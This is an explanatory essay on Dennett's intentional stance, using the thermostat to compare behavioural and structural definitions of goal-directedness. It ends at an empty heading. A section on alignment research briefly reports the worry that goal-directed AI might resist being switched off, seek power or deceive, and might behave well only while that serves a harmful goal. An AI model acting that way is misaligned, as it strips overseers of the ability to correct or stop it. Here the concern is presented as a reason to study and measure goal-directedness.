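# Dennett's intentional stance, the thermostat, and behavioural definitions of goal-directedness

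## Thermostats, goals and two ways to define goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. Most people would say that a dog digging for a bone has a goal and that a stone rolling downhill has none. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what makes the difference, and a household thermostat shows why. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on when the room gets cold and off when the room gets warm. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The thermostat acts as if it wanted the room at 20 °C, so it is not obvious whether it has a goal. But it is just a strip of metal and a switch, and many people who casually say that it "wants" the room warmer would take the word back if pressed.

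### How a simple thermostat works

A thermostat of the simplest kind senses temperature with a bimetallic strip, made of two metals joined back to back. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. One end of the strip carries an electrical contact. In this example, it touches a second contact when the room falls below 19.5 °C, completing the circuit that runs the heater, and breaks the circuit again when the room rises above 20.5 °C.

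Between those two temperatures, the heater stays on or off, whichever it already was. Manufacturers build in this gap, often with a small magnet that holds the contacts together, because a thermostat that switched at exactly 20 °C would keep turning the heater on and off.

Turning the dial moves the strip relative to the other contact. Inside the device, the target temperature is just the distance between these two pieces of metal. The number 20 on the dial is there for the householder and plays no part in the mechanism. The thermostat stores no forecast of the room's temperature and compares no options. Some more elaborate models have an "anticipator", which in a mechanical thermostat is just a wire that warms the strip slightly while the heater runs, so that the contacts open early. If the boiler breaks down, the strip closes the switch, the room goes on cooling, and the thermostat does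 nothing further.

### Intentionality

Philosophers usually discuss cases like this under the heading of intentionality, a technical term that is easy to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. In *Intentionality* (1987), the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland write that "Intentionality is aboutness." They point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

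In philosophy, a mental state has intentionality if it is about something, whether or not it involves doing anything on purpose. Someone who notices the rain has a perception about the rain, and so has intentionality, without intending anything. Intending is one of many mental states that are about something, along with believing, hoping and loving. Dennett uses "intentional" in this sense when he speaks of an "intentional system" in his criterion for having beliefs and desires.

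A thought or desire can be about something that does not exist. A person can only sit next to something that exists, but as Dennett and Haugeland note, a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Likewise, if a thermostat in a room at 15 °C has a goal at all, the goal concerns a warm room that does not exist yet.

Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, held that all mental phenomena have it and that nothing else does. On that view, anyone who says that the bend of the thermostat's strip is about the temperature must accept that the bend is a mental phenomenon.

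One reply is that a machine's states are about things only because of how people use the machine. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this with a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same weight, size and metal. The internal state that counted as detecting a quarter now counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter now counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and many contrast it with the original intentionality of human thought. Dennett and Haugeland doubt that human thought has original intentionality. But anyone who accepts the contrast will probably say that the thermostat's intentionality is derived too, since people chose to attach the strip to a heater and print a temperature scale beside it.

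### Goals, policies and utility functions

Informally, a goal is a state of affairs that a system is trying to bring about or maintain. The word "trying" is troublesome, but AI researchers have two technical terms that let them say much about goals without using it.

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a policy may give probabilities for different actions, as it would for an animal that usually turns left. The thermostat's policy needs no probabilities:

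- below 19.5 °C, heater on;
- above 20.5 °C, heater off;
- anything in between, leave the heater as it is.

The last line means that the thermostat has a very small memory, namely the position of the switch.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are preferred. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese, with a utility of +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For a room at temperature T, one could write

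U(T) = −|T − 20|

which gives 0 at 20 °C, −2 at 18 °C and −3 at 23 °C. The particular numbers matter little. Doubling them all, or adding five to each, leaves the order of preference as it was.

By this measure the thermostat does well but not perfectly, because it lets the room drift half a degree either way. Another utility function gives 0 to any temperature from 19.5 to 20.5 °C and −1 to everything else. By that measure the thermostat is nearly perfect, with a little overshoot while the radiators cool. Both functions describe something the thermostat is good at, but the thermostat contains neither formula. A policy describes what a system does, and a utility function describes what would count as doing it well. An observer who has written down both still has to decide whether the system has the goal or the observer merely supplied it.

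### Behavioural and structural definitions

Under a behavioural definition, whether a system has a goal depends only on what the system does, while under a structural definition it depends on the system's internal workings. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) divide current AI research the same way in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, but they call the structural kind "mechanistic".

Some everyday concepts are defined by what a thing does, and others by what is inside it. An alarm clock is a clock that makes a noise at the time you set. As Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers*, people can predict when one will go off without knowing or caring whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. By contrast, whether someone has a viral infection depends on whether the virus is in their body. An infected person may feel well, and someone who coughs just as an infected person does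 may only have an allergy.

Suppose an engineer replaces the thermostat's bimetallic strip with a small computer. The computer predicts the room's temperature with the heater on and with it off, compares both predictions with the target, and picks the better setting. Suppose also that it switches the heater at exactly the same moments as the strip would have, under all conditions. The strip and the computer then have the same policy, so a behavioural definition must treat them alike, while a structural definition can attribute a goal to the computer alone. For example, a structural definition might require internal search, and only the computer compares options before choosing one.

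The two definitions differ in what makes a system goal-directed, which may not be the same as the evidence people use to judge whether it is. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever without thinking the two are the same thing. Similarly, a researcher with a structural definition may watch a system's behaviour for clues about its workings, and a researcher with a behavioural definition may examine its workings to predict what it would do next.

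### Purpose as feedback

The argument about machines and purposes is older than AI. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one.

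Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They chose a "behavioristic" method, which examines an object's output and how that output relates to its input, and leaves out how the object works inside. They contrasted this with a "functional" method, which studies the object's internal organisation. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

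Rosenblueth and colleagues did not count a clock's behaviour as purposeful. A clock is orderly, and someone built it for a purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach. They also excluded the gun, which can serve a purpose but can just as easily fire at random. They did count a torpedo that seeks its target. It uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course, so that the remaining error controls what it does next. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They thought teleology, the study of things in terms of their ends, had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to mean that a later event could cause an earlier one. Negative feedback does not require this, because the error that controls the behaviour is a present one.

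The categories in the 1943 paper fit a thermostat, though the paper never mentions one. A thermostat's behaviour is purposeful, runs on feedback and is "non-predictive", like that of an amoeba that follows a moving source without working out where it is heading, whereas a cat that runs to where the mouse will be is predictive. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) discussed the thermostat as a feedback loop with no human in it, alongside the governor of a steam engine, in which spinning balls rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valves. Cybernetics, the field named after his book, studied control and communication in animals and machines together and took such regulators as its model.

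Part of the case for treating animals and machines together was that they can fail in similar ways. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently. Wiener compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When the patient reaches for a cigarette, the hand swings past it, then back past it again, in ever wilder arcs. The likeness is good evidence that voluntary movement depends on feedback, but much weaker evidence that anything with feedback has a purpose in the way the patient does.

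Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. The definition rests on how an observer may interpret behaviour, yet they insisted that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". They also classed the torpedo as purposeful, although it has no physiology.

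### Why alignment researchers want a definition

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers need an account of goals because many of their arguments about danger assume a system that has goals. One worry is that an AI would stop people from turning it off. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah traces this worry to simple reasoning. An agent with the goal of fetching coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of survival. The prediction comes entirely from the agent's goal, but nobody expects a thermostat to resist being switched off, so the argument must require something that a thermostat lacks.

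Gathering resources, deceiving people and seeking power are also worries, because they would help with a wide range of long-term goals. Everitt and colleagues therefore call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unsafe or unethical means to a distant end. They add that a lot of ordinary ethics depends on pursuing goals only partway. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. This is a reason to want a measure of how goal-directed a system is, as well as a yes-or-no test.

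Measuring goal-directedness also has practical uses. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call their work preliminary but recommend more research into such measures, which could then become part of safety evaluations of powerful new models. MacDermott and colleagues mention that some prominent researchers would rather build systems that are not agents. Anyone who tries this will need a way to check whether a system is an agent.

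In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that there is no established method for attributing goals to a system. They see two difficulties with relying on behaviour alone. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a system with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that helps it.

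In one experiment, Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a small maze one step at a time towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues describe the key as a distractor, but the model could also be described as having a weak goal of collecting keys, and the same counts would fit.

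## Dennett's criterion for having beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on prediction. People routinely predict each other's behaviour by working out what others believe and want. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well enough this way really does have beliefs and desires. He counted goals among desires, so his criterion also serves as a behavioural definition of goal-directedness.

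### The three stances

Dennett called each method of prediction a "stance". Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In *True Believers*, he gives the example of a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In principle the physical stance should work on anything, but the calculations soon become impossible. For example, nobody can predict a conversation by tracking the atoms in two people.

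Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that a thing will work as designed. People do this when they look at the setting on an alarm clock and conclude that it will ring at seven. A clockmaker can take the same stance in more detail, thinking about the gears but not what metal they are made of. The design stance also works on hearts, kidneys and flowers, because evolution designed them. But it predicts only designed behaviour. As Dennett points out, predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

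Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compared the three stances using a chess-playing computer. A repairer takes the physical stance, because only physics predicts breakdowns. For example, the computer will not reply if it is not plugged in. A programmer who wants to improve the computer takes the design stance, and can predict its next move exactly by following the program's instructions, provided nothing breaks. But the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance, working out the best move and assuming that the computer would play it.

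Each step away from physics saves effort and adds an assumption. The programmer assumes that the machine works. The opponent assumes this too, and also that the program is good at chess. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, accepts that physical predictions override design predictions when they conflict, and that design predictions override intentional ones. But the more accurate predictions usually require more calculation than is practical.

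### How to predict with the intentional stance

Dennett describes the intentional strategy as a series of steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, and next what it ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the predictor works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and expects the system to do it.

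To treat a system as rational, the predictor first assumes that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. No real agent is like this, so the predictor lowers the estimate of the agent's rationality as mistakes come to light. Usually, the agent only needs to draw the few conclusions that matter at the moment for the prediction to work. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go to the cheese.

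Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, people in a room will know if somebody is shouting. They probably won't know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, because it doesn't matter to them, although they could easily count. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. Someone may wrongly believe a story because Jones told it and they correctly believe that Jones is clever and wasn't trying to deceive them.

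The predictor first attributes basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. Strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do. Language makes much more specific desires possible. Dennett's example is a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelet, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Such a desire would be hard to attribute to a creature that could not ask for the meal.

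The word "ought" matters because an observer who could attribute any beliefs and desires to someone could explain any behaviour. Suppose a man is standing under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circularity by holding that, in general, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

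Chess suits the method well because the rules determine most of what a player ought to know and want. Suppose White has opened by moving a pawn to e4, a bishop to c4 and the queen to h5. Black, a computer, has replied with a pawn to e5 and a knight to c6, and is now to move. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. If Black ignores this, the queen will take the pawn and give checkmate.

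Black has 28 legal moves. An opponent using the intentional stance could reason like this:

1. The computer is a rational player.
2. It ought to know where the pieces are and how they move, so it ought to know about the threat to f7.
3. It ought to want to win, so it ought to want to avoid checkmate and keep its pieces.
4. So it will stop the checkmate without giving anything away.

Twenty of the 28 moves allow checkmate at once. Two lose the queen, and two let White take a pawn for nothing. That leaves four: queen to e7, queen to f6, pawn to g6 and knight to h6. The pawn move also attacks White's queen, so it may be the most likely. The opponent still doesn't know what Black will play, but has ruled out six-sevenths of the possibilities without knowing anything about the program. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen moves have any merit.

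The prediction can also go wrong. Suppose the program rates each move by counting the pieces left on the board after it. Black cannot capture anything in this position, so the program rates all 28 moves equally and may well choose one that allows checkmate. Someone who had read the program would have foreseen this. Dennett accepts that intentional predictions fail where a design is poor. As the program makes more blunders, its opponent has to make more exceptions to the assumption that it is rational, and eventually does better to drop the assumption and study the program.

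### From a useful strategy to a criterion

In 1971, Dennett made only a modest claim for this method. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that whether something counts as one depends on the method someone uses to predict it. He thought it beside the point to ask whether the chess computer really had beliefs, because calling them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead wouldn't change anyone's predictions. Anyone could refuse to take the intentional stance towards the computer and "accept its checkmates", since he considered the choice of stance a practical matter.

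Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett went much further, claiming that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, to be a true believer is to be an intentional system, meaning one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable by the strategy. The criterion also covers particular beliefs. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be someone whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

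Dennett had strengthened his criterion from "at least sometimes" to "reliably and voluminously", and he now wrote of beliefs instead of whatnots. He also tried to make the criterion independent of who was doing the predicting. He admitted that his earlier presentation had sometimes invited a more radical reading, on which a thing could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, and he now rejected that reading as intolerable.

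Part of Dennett's earlier view is still compatible with his later one. In 1971, he wrote that a theory that explains behaviour by beliefs and desires relies on a "loan of intelligence", because it assumes that the system is rational. Such a theory cannot explain how the system is rational, so someone must eventually do so by describing a mechanism. The chess opponent can predict that the computer will defend f7 without knowing how it finds the move.

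Dennett never set a threshold for "reliably and voluminously". A natural reading is that most of the predictions must come true, and that there must be many of them, about many different situations. Without a threshold, it is unclear how simple a system can be and still count as intentional. Dennett says that the strategy works on mammals, birds, fish, thermostats and even clams, which he describes as keeping their shells shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed. He also applies it to apple trees, describing some as more cautious than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. Dennett conceded that the list mixes serious attributions with metaphors and perhaps outright frauds, but he declined to sort them because he thought that the job would either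 never end or end arbitrarily.

### The lectern

If lightning meets Dennett's criterion for having beliefs and desires, it is hard to see what would fail it. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Because the prediction is perfect, the lectern and everything else seem to count as believers under Dennett's criterion.

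Dennett answers that the strategy gives us no predictive power here that we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. We could just as well have said that it was afraid of the stairs. With people, animals and computers, by contrast, the intentional strategy is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

Treating the lectern as a believer also breaks the strategy's own rules. The predictor is supposed to attribute beliefs that the system's experience has made available, but a lectern has no experience. The strategy also yields only one prediction about the lectern, so its predictions are not voluminous.

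Dennett's main reason for denying that a lectern has beliefs is that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict it any better than we already could. This test depends on what "we" already know. The stance helps us with a chess computer because we can't follow its program step by step at the speed of a game. If a being could follow both the program and our own workings that quickly, the stance wouldn't help it predict the computer or us, so by the same test neither would have beliefs.

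### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick had put a version of this problem to Dennett. In Dennett's retelling, we are visited by Martians so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict our behaviour from physics alone, without supposing that anyone believes anything. For example, they know the Dow Jones closing figure days in advance because they can calculate where the ink will fall on the tape. If a believer is just something that is useful to treat as one, then for the Martians we are not believers.

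Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. The broker could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, or someone else could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who fail to notice that in each case somebody orders 500 shares have missed a real pattern, just as someone who thinks that only one make of spark plug could fit an engine has not understood the engine.

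Dennett makes the same point on a smaller scale with an imagined mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Suppose someone moves the bar an inch further away. A law about the mouse's bodily movements would predict that it takes four steps and jabs its nose into empty air, but anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food expects a fifth step.

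Martians could calculate what the mouse would do in each case and what the market would do after each possible phone call. They would find that many physically different events had the same result. They would then have discovered the pattern, which is compatible with Dennett's claim that it was already there.

The Martians also need far more information than we do. Dennett imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the moment five miles away when the car slows to avoid a collision. The Martian would find the human's success inexplicable.

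Dennett noticed a flaw in this story, since a Martian who competes with a human is already treating the human as something with beliefs. He concluded that the Martians must at least see themselves as intentional systems if they observe, predict and communicate. That may be right, but it shows only that they have the concept of a believer, so the case for an objective pattern in human behaviour has to rest on examples like the stockbroker.

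### What makes a pattern real

*Real Patterns* gives the word "pattern" a more exact meaning. Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots in each row, which produced five black bars, and adding random errors, more in some pictures than in others. One picture was almost perfect, while another had so many errors that nobody could tell it from random dots.

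Anyone can send one of these pictures by listing its 900 dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. For the almost perfect picture, a much shorter message is enough: ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adapted this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing shorter than the series itself will reproduce it.

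The saving depends on the noise, meaning the share of dots that break the pattern. If that share is p, then an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, about 730 bits at 25%, and the full 900 bits at 50%. The rule about the bars takes a few more bits. So the rule shortens the message by less than a fifth at 25% noise, even though the bars are easy to see, and doesn't shorten it at all at 50%.

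By this definition, a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. The bars would be almost invisible if someone printed the same data as a string of letters and digits, and creatures with different senses might notice patterns that we miss. But Dennett was unwilling to say that the noisiest picture still had bars in it, although he knew the program had started with them. Whether a pattern exists depends on whether it shortens the description of the data, not on what process produced the data.

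Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to beliefs. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the grid perfectly, so the physical stance never fails. But some groups of cells behave like objects, such as the "glider", a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Predicting where a glider will go is much quicker than calculating every cell, but riskier, because other cells that are on may break it up.

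In principle, someone could build a computer out of such objects and have it play chess. Predicting its next move cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who knew it was playing chess could just look for the best move. Dennett thought this kind of shortcut saves about as much work when we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them. On this account, beliefs and desires are real because describing people in terms of them makes prediction so much easier.

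### Is belief in the eye of the beholder?

Dennett described two views of belief that most people take to be the only options. On one, whether someone has a belief is like whether they have a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is like whether they have style, which depends on who is asking and why. Dennett wanted something from both, and held that adopting the intentional stance is optional but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. *Real Patterns* gives the example of a sailor off the coast of Maine, who is free to navigate by a road map of Kansas but will do better with a nautical chart.

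He called this a "milder sort of realism". A stronger realist, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, expects each belief to correspond to a structure in the brain. Dennett thought this might turn out to be true, but that the success of the intentional stance did not depend on it. He also said that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there might be no fact about exactly what they believe. A stronger realist would insist that there is one, even if the intentional strategy cannot find it.

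The definition by compression does help with the Martians, because how much shorter a description is than a list of dots does not depend on how fast the reader can calculate. But it doesn't quite deal with the lectern. If someone records the lectern's position every minute for a year, "It wants to stay where it is" is far shorter than the resulting list, so the lectern seems to qualify again. "It stays where it is" is shorter still, but Dennett's definition compares a description only with the full list, not with other descriptions.

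James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition of a real pattern, which rules out a pattern if another one describes the same data more economically. McAllister (2026) objects in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that this would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think the world is like that. Dennett could not accept the definition as it stands, because he allowed several real patterns in the same data. He could accept a narrower rule, that talk of beliefs and desires must give shorter or better predictions than the best description without it. This rule would exclude the lectern without reference to what anyone already knows.

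A harder problem comes from Dennett's example of a woman called Ella. Two observers, Brown and Jones, each have a simple account of what Ella believes and wants, and both accounts predict her well enough to win money in bets. But they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each treats the wrong predictions as noise. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them would then be "up to the observer".

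This concedes part of the charge. It is an objective fact that both accounts predict Ella well, but which beliefs she has depends partly on who is interpreting her. This is also a problem for the 1981 criterion, which identifies someone's beliefs by the most predictive interpretation and so doesn't determine what they believe when two interpretations tie. Dennett thought that radically different interpretations would hardly ever tie for human beings, because there is so much behaviour to fit. He compared this to a coded message, which has fewer possible solutions the longer it is. By the same reasoning, ties should be common for simple systems. The language model that kept picking up a useless key is a small example, since two accounts of its goals fit the same behaviour.

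McAllister goes further and argues that all patterns are equally real. Any data set is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, which you can call noise. So every pattern is present in the data at some level of noise, and McAllister thinks that any cut-off would be arbitrary. In his view, successful prediction does not single out some patterns as real, because if a pattern fits new data worse than old data, we have only learned that the noise is greater than we thought. Compression does not single them out either, because the same cause can leave the same pattern in two experiments with different noise, and a bogus pattern may then compress the second data set better than the pattern left by the cause.

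The argument about compression would mean that Dennett's criterion excludes nothing, not even the lectern, but it assumes that a pattern is real if something in the world caused it. Dennett did not assume this, as the noisiest of his six pictures shows. His test was whether someone could get rich by betting on the pattern, and chance seems a less arbitrary cut-off for that test. Someone who invents a pattern by tossing a coin for each dot will get about half of the new dots right, and will not get rich. Astrology fails for the same reason, since, as Dennett remarks, people have made money by selling its patterns but never by betting on them.

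Whether an intentional prediction beats chance depends on how chance is defined. If a heater is off 90% of the time, a person who always guesses "off" will be right just as often, without attributing a goal to anything. Intentional predictions that are right 85% of the time do better than a coin toss but worse than always guessing "off".

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, defends the idea of real patterns but thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model for it. A glider shows up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas scientists usually accept that something is real when several independent kinds of evidence point to it, as they did with atoms. Human beliefs do fairly well by this standard. If someone believes a bridge is unsafe, it may show in what they say, which way they drive and whether they let their children cross. The case is weaker for a chess computer's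 desire to protect its king, which shows only in its moves.

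## Why Dennett counts the thermostat

Dennett counted the thermostat as an intentional system, but only just. In *True Believers* he called it about the most "degenerate" case that could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment, and described deciding what it believes as a "ludicrous, but blessedly simple" problem. He thought it worth solving because the same principles apply when people work out what other people believe.

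### Half a dozen beliefs

Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, "going along with the gag". It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that turning on the boiler is the way to warm the room. That is enough to predict its behaviour using the intentional strategy. If the room has cooled to 18 °C, a thermostat that wants it at 20 °C ought to believe that the room is too cold and therefore turn on the boiler, which it does.

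Dennett then says that this credits the thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He replaces the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The letters could stand for many things, because the same control mechanism, with different devices at its input and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. For example:

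| Letter | Heated room | Water tank | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the room | the tank | the train |
| F | warm | full | fast |
| G | cold | empty | slow |
| K | turn on the boiler | open the inlet valve | open the throttle |

A float in a water tank could push the same contact that the thermostat's bending strip pushes now. The switch would work as before, but between two water levels instead of between 19.5 and 20.5 °C.

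This argument is more convincing for the switch than for the whole device. A bimetallic strip bends with temperature, and no rewiring will make it sense speed. So if the strip is part of the thermostat, F must have something to do with warmth. But the same thermostat could control a greenhouse or an incubator, and even in a living room its state might be about the air, the wall or just the strip. As Dennett says, the thermostat's connection to the world is too poor to settle what its state is about, although it rules out slightly more than he allows.

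For Dennett, we can still say that the thermostat has a belief about one particular boiler simply because someone has fastened it to that boiler. Similarly, moving the drinks machine to Panama changed which coin its internal state detected, without changing anything inside it.

### Adding senses, knowledge and ways to act

Dennett next imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also gives it some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. Its new tasks include choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checking the weather stripping that keeps out draughts.

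The state we called believing that the room is too cold now has many more connections. It can result from a low reading, a shivering visitor or a complaint, and it can lead the device to light the boiler, order fuel or look for a draught. It can also combine with other states. If the device believes that the room is too cold and that the boiler is already on, it has a reason to check the windows.

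These connections make the device much harder to use for anything else. The old thermostat's switch could control the speed of a train well. If someone installed the new device instead, it would speed the train up whenever a passenger shivered, and it would treat being in Winnipeg in December as evidence that the train was going too slowly.

Dennett states the point more formally using models, in the logician's sense. A formal system is a set of symbols with rules for using them, and a model assigns things to the symbols so that the rules hold. The table gives three models of the simple thermostat. Each sense, fact or action added to the device rules out some models, until in practice only one is left. Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room, because "we cannot imagine another niche" in which it would work. He adds that the choice of model is never forced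 in principle, since some very strange environment might fit equally well.

The device and its environment constrain each other. If the device stays in one state, only a very specific environment will suit it. If somebody moves it, its sensors will usually detect the difference and put it into a new state that suits the new place. If somebody carries a simple thermostat from a living room at 18 °C in Oxford to an office at 18 °C in Winnipeg, its strip will stay bent at the same angle. The improved thermostat would detect different people and might start looking for a local fuel dealer. Dennett thinks people mean this close match when they say that an organism contains a representation of its environment.

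A close match with one environment is not enough for belief. A door key may fit only one lock, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about that lock. Dennett could reply that a key does not change when someone takes it to another door, and that the intentional strategy does not help predict what the key does. The second reply matters more, because it means a close match determines what a thing's beliefs are about only if the thing already has beliefs.

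### Twin Earth

Dennett concludes that if someone keeps improving a thermostat in this way, there is "no magic moment" at which it first begins to represent its surroundings. The thermostat's representation places very few demands on its surroundings. A fancier thermostat's representation places more, a household robot's places more still, and "finally you reach us".

Dennett uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to argue that even human beliefs are not definitely about particular things. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth, with a double of you, except for some difference that you cannot detect, such as the chemical composition of what people there call water. If someone instantly swapped you with your double, you would not notice. In the same way, the simple control mechanism cannot detect whether it is regulating temperature, speed or a volume of water.

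Almost any environment, even a water tank with the right float, could be a thermostat's Twin Earth, a substitute that leaves its internal state unchanged. Yours would have to be almost an exact replica of Earth, or you would notice a difference and your state would change. Even so, your internal organisation doesn't quite determine what your beliefs are about, which also depends on your actual surroundings. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar, not its twin, because that is the one you are connected to. Dennett gave the same reason for what a thermostat's beliefs are about.

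Dennett did not think this made people much like thermostats. He wrote that the difference of degree is so great that understanding how a simple intentional system works inside gives "very little basis" for understanding a complex one.

### The argument in steps

Dennett does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.
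2. The intentional strategy reliably predicts what a thermostat does.
3. So a thermostat has beliefs and desires.
4. What a system's beliefs are about depends on which environments it would work in and which one it is actually connected to.
5. Many environments would suit a thermostat and hardly any others would suit a person, but a series of small improvements leads from one to the other.
6. So a thermostat's beliefs differ from a person's only in degree.

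The argument depends mainly on premise 1. Premises 4 and 5 take up most of the passage, but as the door key shows, they are about what beliefs concern, and someone who doubts that the thermostat has any beliefs can accept both. That person could say that beliefs begin gradually, somewhere between the simple thermostat and the one that buys its own fuel. Similarly, no single hair separates bald men from hairy ones, but some men have no hair at all. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes this point about thermostats in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), noting that on any scale of degree some things can "fall right off the bottom end".

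The gradual series helps Dennett against someone who thinks human beliefs have a special kind of content that no machine could acquire by small improvements. That person has to either say which improvement would fail or reject premise 4.

### What the criterion implies about a believer's insides

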